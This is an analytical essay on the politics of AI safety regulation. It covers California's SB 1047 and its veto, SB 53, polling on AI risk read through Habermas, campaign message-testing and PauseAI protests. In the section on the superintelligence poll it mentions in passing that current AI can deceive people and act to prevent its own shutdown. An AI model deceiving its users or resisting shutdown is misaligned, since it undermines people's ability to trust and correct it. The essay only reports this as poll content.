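Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and anything dangerous to disclose, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Before release, it had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat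 the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

The Attorney General would enforce these requirements in court. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, that comes to about $10 million and $30 million. Employees could take their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner even if their employer had broken no law, and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

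### Sponsors, opponents and committees

In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill that a legislator carries. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power. The legislature's analyses list the sponsors but do not attribute particular clauses to any of them, so it is unclear who drafted what.

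Their letters, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes at length, show different concerns. The Center for AI Safety cited researchers' warnings that the next generation of models might be dangerous. Economic Security California Action wrote about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which controlled access to cloud computing and large models. It defended a clause requiring cloud companies and developers to publish their prices and not discriminate between customers.

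Besides the sponsors, 38 organisations supported the bill in April. Most were AI safety groups, student societies, start-ups and investors, but they also included an ironworkers' council and Indivisible, a grassroots political network. The nine registered opponents were all business or industry associations, and neither list was very representative of Californians.

Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee's staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said otherwise. They cited the statement on extinction and quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI who both endorsed the bill. The staff appealed to the standing of the people giving the warning and did not examine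 their grounds.

Wiener's more substantial argument for the threshold was that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, and that tests of existing models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He concluded that it was prudent to start testing at a size nobody had yet reached. President Biden's executive order used the same figure, 10<sup>26</sup>. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce answered that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, and that the number would be obsolete within a year.

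The coalition also attacked a provision in the April text covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. The staff agreed that this was unclear, since nobody could say who would choose the benchmarks. Wiener promised to work on it. By June, that provision had been removed and the $100 million cost test had been added.

One objection to SB 1047 led to the removal of an exemption for developers, which the objectors cannot have wanted. Early versions of the bill let a developer escape most duties by certifying that a model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company cannot test a model before training it. Senate staff thought the Chamber had misread the bill, which only required a developer to determine whether it could give the certificate. Assembly staff quoted the same complaint and removed the exemption,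 so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it unanimously in June. The final votes in both houses also produced large majorities, though reports of the counts differ slightly. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30–9 in the Senate the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49–15 for the Assembly, and his *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29–9 for the Senate. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* names 48 Assembly members in favour. California legislators can add or change votes after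 a roll call, which probably explains the discrepancy.

### How the proposed regulator disappeared

The most instructive amendment concerns the Frontier Model Division, an office that the April text would have created in the state's Department of Technology. It would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, written safety standards, accredited outside auditors and advised the Attorney General on violations. Developers who could not rule out a hazardous capability would have had to follow its guidance. The Senate committee's staff thought the office might need more resources and a stronger role.

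In June the Assembly committee gave the Division that stronger role. The bill now required outside audits from 2028, by auditors the Division accredited, and let the Division change the computing thresholds from 2027. The committee's staff saw a problem with letting the same officials decide which companies the law covered and how strictly to treat them. To secure "proper transparency, accountability, and public participation", the committee placed the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models with five members. Each house of the legislature would appoint one member. The governor would appoint the other three, one each from academia, industry and the open-source community, which publishes software for others to use and alter.

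Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it would support the bill if the legislature substantially amended it. It did not want the state to enforce detailed rules before any harm had occurred. Instead, companies would design their own safety protocols and face penalties if these failed, which would give them a reason to design good ones. This plan was incompatible with the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have had the power to write binding guidance.

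In August, as the bill passed through the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Wiener accepted amendments that removed the Division. Anthropic's letter may not have been the only cause, since appropriations committees consider cost and Pluribus News reported that the change would probably make the bill cheaper. The same amendments removed criminal penalties for perjury and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or a threat to public safety.

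In the final text, the existing Government Operations Agency took over the power to update the thresholds, regulate audits and issue guidance. Developers had to "consider" the guidance but did not have to follow it. The Board remained, with nine members, and had to approve what the agency wrote. In a further letter, Anthropic (2024) still worried that the audits and the agency kept some enforcement before harm occurred, but judged that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks.

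| Provision | April | June, with the committee's amendments | August, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | As in June |
| Harm from weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Harm from cyberattacks or autonomous crime | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | As in June, with narrower wording |
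| What developers owe | A finding that they can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a board of five | Board of nine over an existing agency |

Public argument changed this bill. Critics put their reasons in writing, legislators' staff examined them, and the text was amended. The amendments mostly concerned who would supervise the companies, when the state could step in and how much care it could demand. The harms the bill covered hardly changed. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI training, had asked the legislature to add independent audits and drop the $500 million damage threshold, arguing that a system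 able to help attack infrastructure needs attention whatever the cost of the damage. The legislature added the audits but kept the threshold.

Anthropic, which the Division would have supervised, successfully objected to it. The company had real expertise, and its argument deserved an answer on the merits. But Habermas's 2006 warning about corporations applies here, because a company in that position can afford to study every draft and propose replacement wording. The final text also omits the rule on published prices and fair access, which the large companies had less reason to like. Economic Security California Action had defended that rule, and it was still in the June version.

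### The governor's veto

By September the industry had split. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. In a June letter, current and former employees of AI companies had written that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that corporate governance would not change this. The Assembly committee's staff opened their analysis with that letter. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, told Wiener in an August letter that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. Some members of Wiener's own party also opposed the bill. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported the objections of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker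 of the US House of Representatives. Supporters and opponents also produced rival polls.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that safety protocols were necessary, and that the state might have to act without Congress, but he rejected the way the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law that left them out could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for its most basic functions.

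The Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument in April. It concerns ends as well as means, because a law organised around uses would have covered hospitals, courts and employers, and would have listed quite different harms. It is weaker as a reason for a veto, since a law that misses some dangerous models may still be better than none. Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments rarely work out well for the public.

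Newsom's other reason was lack of evidence. He wanted rules that rested on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he wrote that any framework must "keep pace with the technology itself". He promised to work with legislators, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics. This reliance on empirical analysis and experts comes close to the technocratic attitude Habermas criticised in 1968, but Newsom was an elected governor using a constitutional power and giving public reasons for it. He had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous month. The attention to catastrophe in 2024 had therefore not stopped California from legislating on other problems, contrary to what some critics of AI safety would have predicted.

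The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had originally received at least 27 votes in the Senate, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the number needed for an override.

### SB 53 and the federal drafts

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's office called it "a group of top experts", a phrase quoted in a later analysis by the California Legislature. The group delivered its final report in June 2025. In July, Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, around the group's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* summed up those recommendations as "trust, but verify".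 Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and they may not silence or punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law does not generally ban releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) was more critical, reporting that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. The two accounts are compatible, since a critic may value the same provisions that a company considers needlessly prescriptive.

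SB 53 still defines a frontier model by the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Newsom had criticised as a basis for regulation, although its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law also raised the threshold for property damage to $1 billion. Newsom's veto had questioned the whole approach, but after nine months of expert work it led to a lighter law covering much the same models and dangers.

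Other states have since taken a similar course. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress may override them. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the suspension would cover state laws on AI development, which appears to include SB 53. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also displace state AI laws, but in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to stop unsafe models. If Congress passed something like the Senate draft, Californians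 would lose their state law, but the federal government would have a stronger power over unsafe models than SB 1047 had offered.

### Elected legislators and expert definitions

SB 1047 would have gone fairly far in opening AI safety decisions to outside challenge. Company boards had been deciding alone whether a model was safe enough to release, and the bill would have let a court reject their decision. The duties themselves were less new. Wiener said the bill would codify testing that companies had already agreed to with President Biden (CalMatters, 2024). Each developer would still have written its own safety plan, and a court judging whether it had taken reasonable care would have compared that plan with those of other developers. The public would have seen only redacted versions. The bill included a formal finding that it limited the public's right of access to official documents because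 full plans might contain company secrets or dangerous information.

The bill does badly on definition because it does not require anyone to consult unions, patients' groups or consumer organisations. The nine-seat Board would have included people from industry and the open-source community, AI academics, and experts in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure security. The legislature would have filled two other seats, for which the bill states no qualifications. When revising the thresholds, the agency would have had to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government.

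SB 1047 also provided for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and for a 14-member consortium to plan it. Members could come from universities and the AI field, but also from affected workers' unions and from among ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups. This section would take effect only if the legislature later funded it. The drafters evidently knew how to include such people in a technical project, but they did not give them a part in defining danger.

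The exchange of reasons over SB 1047 was much better than the acclamation Habermas feared. Opponents and some supporters won changes to the text, though both failed on other points, and the AI safety specialists did not simply get their way. Still, nearly all of those who argued effectively were organisations with lawyers, researchers or a business at stake. When the Senate committee's staff had to defend the claim that the danger existed, they relied on the reputation of the people who had warned of it.

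SB 1047 had no legal effect, and its successor, SB 53, is binding but requires less. The California legislature can in principle reopen the matter by amending SB 53 at any time. A three-year federal suspension would remove that option while it lasted, though voters could press Congress, which is also elected, to change course.

How much the specialists' role should count against the bill depends on what they decided. Few legislators could calculate how many operations a dangerous model needs, and it is not undemocratic to ask someone who can. But setting the threshold at $500 million, and choosing mass death and ruined infrastructure as the harms that justified a new law, required no knowledge of computing. Any legislator could have argued for $50 million, or for also covering harm from a model that wrongly cut thousands of people off from medical care. SB 1047 passed through elected committees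 and public votes in both houses, which satisfies most of what Habermas asked of the political centre in his later work. It falls well short of the discussion he wanted in 1968, because the amendments least addressed the questions that citizens were best able to answer.

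## Opinion polls as evidence of public will

Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 cited polls to claim that Californians agreed with them. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute announced "broad and overwhelming support" for the bill (*Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI*, 2024). In August a survey for the California Chamber of Commerce put opponents 18 points ahead. So many Californians are unlikely to have changed their minds within a month. The pollsters had described the bill in very different words, and many respondents had no settled view of it.

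Advocates publish polls partly to persuade legislators that voting for regulation is safe. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to campaign against catastrophic AI risk, is open about this. In its September 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, it wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that its mission included pressing lawmakers to act. In February 2026 it surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states for *New Polling: Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. State campaigns also use polls. According to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026), people polled about a Massachusetts bill generally backed nine proposed rules, such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting urgent safety problems. Other campaigners use polls to claim a mandate or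 to find out which messages persuade.

### What a poll leaves out

Habermas had already objected to this use of surveys in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*. In the liberal ideal he described, a vote only concluded a continuous public controversy, whereas a poll counts answers without requiring any controversy. He complained that opinion researchers had changed the concept of public opinion to fit their method, replacing the public with the "group" and opinion with "attitude". Even a private wish for a car or a refrigerator could then count as public opinion if it mattered to the administration. He argued that survey answers do not become public opinion just because a government takes them into account.

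Habermas borrowed a more exact test for telling a public from a mass from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills. In a public, nearly as many people express opinions as receive them, anyone can answer back, discussion can lead to effective action, and the authorities do not control it. In a mass, a few people speak and the rest cannot reply. Survey respondents do express an opinion, but only on a question somebody else chose, and they never hear one another. A respondent who thinks the question misses the point can do little more than tick "not sure".

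Habermas's main example was the West German election of 1957. The governing parties tested four measures beforehand. They presented the ageing Chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, with "his team", campaigned on fear and security, persuaded industrialists to postpone price rises until after the vote, and passed a reform that raised pensions for about six million people. Habermas conceded that the pensions met a real need, but surveys showed that most people had no clear idea what the reform was, even though the big newspapers had covered it thoroughly. It never became an explicit issue in the campaign. He compared the result to the "everything for the people, nothing by the people" of enlightened absolutism.

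By 2006 Habermas saw a modest role for polls. He thought that politicians and audiences form their idea of public opinion by comparing what the media publish with what pollsters record. On this view, a poll can correct a false impression. A decent sample also includes people who never write to a committee. But Habermas did not want politicians simply to follow the polls. Rosenkranz (2011) reports that in an article on European integration he attacked Chancellor Angela Merkel for "opinion-poll dominated opportunism".

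### Four polls on one bill

The polls on SB 1047 show how much results depend on the wording of the question. In May 2024, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful new AI systems before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the Attorney General. The question included no objections to the proposal. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents supported it, rising to 82 per cent after they heard more about its main provisions.

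The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians online on 9 July. The opening question described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave supporters' argument that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and opponents' argument that the bill would create needless red tape, push companies out of California, and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Fifty-nine per cent supported the bill, 20 opposed it and 22 were not sure.

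The Chamber's survey followed in August. Rosenblatt (2024) published the full wording in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* but did not name the client. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small start-ups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". Immediately before the question, they read that companies might leave the state and take jobs with them. Twenty-eight per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

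The question gave no argument for the bill, and its reference to small start-ups was misleading because the bill covered only developers of very expensive models. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (2024), a news article reposted on an internet forum by the user sl8, described the survey as a push poll. That term usually means canvassing that only pretends to collect answers. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, did collect and publish answers, so it seems fairer to call this a real survey with a loaded question.

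After critics objected to its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote another with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. Their question listed safety protocols, audits, certificates of compliance, a new state board and civil actions by the Attorney General. They wrote that opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and safety research. They gave the supporters' case in much the same words as in July. Sixty-two per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

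| Poll (2024) | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | For the bill only | 77% | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | For and against | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | Against the bill only | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | For and against, worded jointly | 62% | 25% |

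Support varied by 49 points across the polls. They differed in date and sample as well as wording, but no event that summer would explain a fall from 59 to 28 per cent and a recovery to 62. The joint poll's result was within the margins of error of the institute's July result, so the institute had not produced its July majority by wording alone. Most Californians who read a short, fair account of both sides probably did favour the bill.

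Support for the bill may have weakened as respondents to the joint poll learned more about the dispute. Its lead was 37 points at first. After respondents read longer arguments from each side, 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and organisations on each side, the figures were 48 and 33 per cent, a lead of 15 points. The questions were not identical, so the decline is only suggestive.

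The July survey gives similar reason for caution. Although 59 per cent supported the bill in the first question, only 47 per cent said later that their representatives should vote for it, and 38 per cent were not sure. Three questions after that, the institute asked whether the bill was too aggressive, not aggressive enough or "just right", with no "not sure" option, and 60 per cent chose "just right". At least some of them must have been among those who were not sure how their representatives should vote.

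The same happened with the question of whether California or Congress should act. Rosenblatt asked which level of government was best placed to make AI policy, and 51 per cent said federal, against 25 per cent for the states. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 per cent wanted to leave AI to the federal government. People can, without contradiction, prefer a federal law and still want a state law while there is no federal one, so both sides could quote an accurate figure.

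In the dispute over amendments, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reported that 65 per cent supported the bill as written, and presented this as disagreement with Anthropic's proposed changes. The institute's July survey had found 53 per cent in favour of the Frontier Model Division and 13 per cent against, with a third unsure, but the legislature removed the Division. Newsom vetoed the bill, although 52 per cent in the same survey wanted him to sign it and 14 per cent wanted a veto.

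### The superintelligence poll of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute released a national poll with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence for the time being. The poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as a system that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They were told that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that the technology was controversial, with proponents expecting enormous benefits and critics warning of extreme risks.

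Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence, either ever or until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Thirty per cent chose "never", so about a third of all respondents would accept superintelligence if that condition were met. In separate questions, which let respondents support several approaches at once, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Among those who knew least about AI, 39 per cent supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation and an immediate pause were that group's two most popular choices.

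The campaign's summaries overstated the data. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached that figure by subtracting the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. The remaining 95 per cent included undecided people and roughly one in ten adults content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that AI developers had not asked humanity for its consent and adding, "We did." The institute had surveyed 2,000 people, all of them Americans.

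The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a "clear mandate" for caution and strong independent oversight. This mandate is odd from Habermas's point of view because respondents, when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, most often chose international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators and independent scientific bodies. Most people may well distrust the companies and still prefer to leave the decision to other specialists.

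The institute also stressed that people who knew more about AI worried more. Among the most knowledgeable group, 79 per cent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the least knowledgeable. But the knowledge test gave points for knowing that current AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. These facts are among the main reasons for worry, so the test itself partly produced the correlation. People who called themselves experts or used AI often were, if anything, more willing to give the companies a say.

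### Independent surveys in 2026

Pollsters not campaigning on the issue have since found broadly similar opinions. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. Sixty-four per cent of respondents, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly.

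Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86 per cent of a national sample of adults thought AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent did not. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a consumer advocacy group's collection of useful polls, cites a Gallup finding that 80 per cent of Americans in 2025 wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower progress. Because both questions mention a slowdown, the answers are more informative than a plain yes to "safety", though respondents did not have to say how much delay they would accept.

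The results on a pause differ sharply from those of 2025. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute's poll had found 64 per cent in favour of an immediate pause until developers proved the technology safe, which is a stricter condition. The results probably differ because Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between stopping and slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A legislator could fairly conclude from these polls that a large majority wants companies to go more slowly and under outside supervision, but the polls support a halt much less clearly.

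Quinnipiac also found that 73 per cent of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, although critics often describe this idea as a preoccupation of specialists. But when asked to compare two dangers, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC survey, roughly eight in ten called protecting workers a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. When polls ask about several dangers, the public ranks them differently from many AI safety organisations.

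### How much the issue matters to voters

Concern about AI has not made it a leading election issue. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Gallup reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Pew's survey also found the economy at the top (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). AP-NORC found that the economy and living costs mattered far more to voters than AI did, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also mentions another poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

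In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in California, 47 per cent said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, while 38 per cent said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator. A governor could ignore majority support of this kind at little risk. In 2026, voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

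The support still has value when voters rank the issue low. Few voters would put food safety at the top of a list, but most would be angry to learn that nobody inspected the meat. However, a low ranking gives organised interests more influence over the details of a law, and advocates who want more than general approval have to make people care more about the issue.

### Testing which messages mobilise people

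In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how. Two of the four authors worked for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI in order to mobilise people, and another worked for the campaign agency Blue State. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it. But they argue that three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement, and that people in AI safety wrongly expected others to react to the warnings as they had.

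An October 2025 survey used maximum difference scaling to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This made even people who call everything "very important" in ordinary surveys choose between messages. Each respondent did this 15 times, so an average message came up about three times per person. A message's score rose when respondents picked it as the most compelling and fell when they picked it as the least.

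Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well, with little difference between the three versions. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Google searches showed a similar pattern. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even around the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose together in August 2025 after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

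Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things that resemble their own experience. They admit that nobody had tested these explanations on AI messages. The scaling method only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether any of them would persuade people to sign anything. In their focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. The high score for jobs may therefore overstate how many people would act. Quinnipiac's finding that 73 per cent worried about human survival is compatible with the low score for extinction, because people can share that worry and still find other messages more compelling.

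The authors advise campaigners to begin with jobs, children, mental health and relationships. They expect public anger about harms in these areas to produce laws on safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, they sorted respondents into 20 clusters by their answers to 15 questions, and recommended as audiences two clusters that worried about AI and were likely to take civic action. One consists of well-educated people in mid-level office jobs who use AI a lot and fear for their careers, and the other of older, more affluent people who follow the news and worry about the world in general.

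### Listening to the public or marketing to it

One can see this as listening to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people what troubled them and told their own movement that it had been talking about the wrong things. They report that respondents worried about dignity and respect at work as well as wages, and that many saw AI as part of an economic system that already treated them badly. A focus-group member in Florida said that capitalism depends on exploiting free or cheap labour. If campaigners took such views seriously, the public would be redefining the problem, which critics accuse AI safety of preventing. A campaigner who fears extinction can also talk about jobs without being dishonest, provided they care about both.

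The case for calling it marketing is that the authors chose their goal, reducing catastrophic risk, before they asked anybody, and tested only how to gain support for it. In Habermas's terms, they treated a practical question as a technical one. They introduce their search for audiences by asking who is "easiest to convince". In 1962 Habermas described election managers who aimed tested appeals at undecided voters, and he warned that such appeals lose their connection with arguments as they become more effective.

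What the authors say about possible failure seems to me to settle the matter largely in favour of marketing, at least for this paper.

They worry that public pressure might "stall at shallow interventions", such as age restrictions on chatbots. But for a parent who wants a child to stop confiding in a machine, an age restriction may be the right law. Campaigners who were listening to the public would have to count it as a success, even if it did nothing about extinction. The proposed remedies also include no protection for jobs, although jobs scored highest. A campaign could instead use the same research to add the public's demands to its own.

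### Answers after hearing both sides

In his 2006 lecture, Habermas points to another way of finding out what people think, the deliberative poll developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the questionnaire again. Habermas also cites research by James Druckman, who found that people who talk with a mixed group are less swayed by how a question is framed. If that holds for AI, discussion should narrow a gap like the 49 points between the polls on SB 1047.

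One of Habermas's examples concerned the risks of genetically modified plants, a technology with large commercial interests behind it. Experts from multinational companies discussed these risks with counter-experts from non-governmental organisations, under the auspices of a social science centre in Berlin. The participants could answer one another, which respondents to the AI Policy Institute's joint poll could not, but they were specialists, so the discussion left out the general public that a survey samples.

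A deliberative poll on SB 1047 would have let a random group of Californians question both Wiener and the Chamber of Commerce. Its organisers would still have chosen the briefing material and written the questionnaire, so they too could have defined the problem without the participants. To avoid that, they would have had to let participants add questions, including some about which harms the bill should cover.

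## The pause protests and the dispute over building a mass movement

Unlike survey respondents, protesters choose to come and can write their own placards. The protests that grew out of AI safety began with very few people. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a pause in AI training. The letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman 2026). PauseAI first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot 2026) that the group started in London with just him and one other person outside Google DeepMind's office.

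### Who marched, and for what

The London protests stayed small for almost three years. In October 2023, before an international summit on AI safety, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023) announced Pause AI's "biggest protest yet", calling for a global moratorium. In February 2025, about 20 people stood in Parliament Square to demand a temporary stop (Jones, *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*).

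The march of 28 February 2026 was much larger. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. A former story editor in the film industry and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind around King's Cross. PauseAI UK's sign-up page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause "in principle". Each company would pause only if all the others did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries kept to a treaty.

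This was a mild demand, because a chief executive could meet it and carry on as before until every competitor agreed. PauseAI (2026) noted in its press release that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already met the demand. The coalition asked more of the British government. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition wanted a global pause on frontier research and citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would bind the government.

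PauseAI put attendance at more than 300. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimated 300 at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands", which no other count supports. Even the lower figure overstates support for a pause, since the two groups brought roughly equal numbers.

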